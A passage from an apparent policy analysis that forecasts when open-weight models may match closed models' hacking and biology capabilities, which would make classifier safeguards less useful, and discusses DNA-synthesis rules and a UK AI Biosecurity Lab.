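That gives tasks of about 13 and 45 hours by February 2027. Open-weight models 5.7 months behind would be one doubling behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long. Classifiers would provide even less time than these estimates suggest if an open-weight model matched Astra before January 2027, and more if none had done so by April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, which is some reason to expect a longer delay.

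Biology has no comparable trend because one large trial gives only a single data point. A trial of about 630 novices with late-2026 models would be the most useful new evidence. A clear doubling of the success rate would mean the deadline had passed and open-weight models already needed urgent attention. Little or no effect would suggest that developers have more time, at least with novices. A second trial could test trained biologists, whom the first would leave out.

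Barriers outside the models could also postpone the deadline. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew qualified praise from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If suppliers reliably refused dangerous orders, good advice from a model, whether guarded or open-weight, would be less useful to an attacker. Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the newspaper that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".
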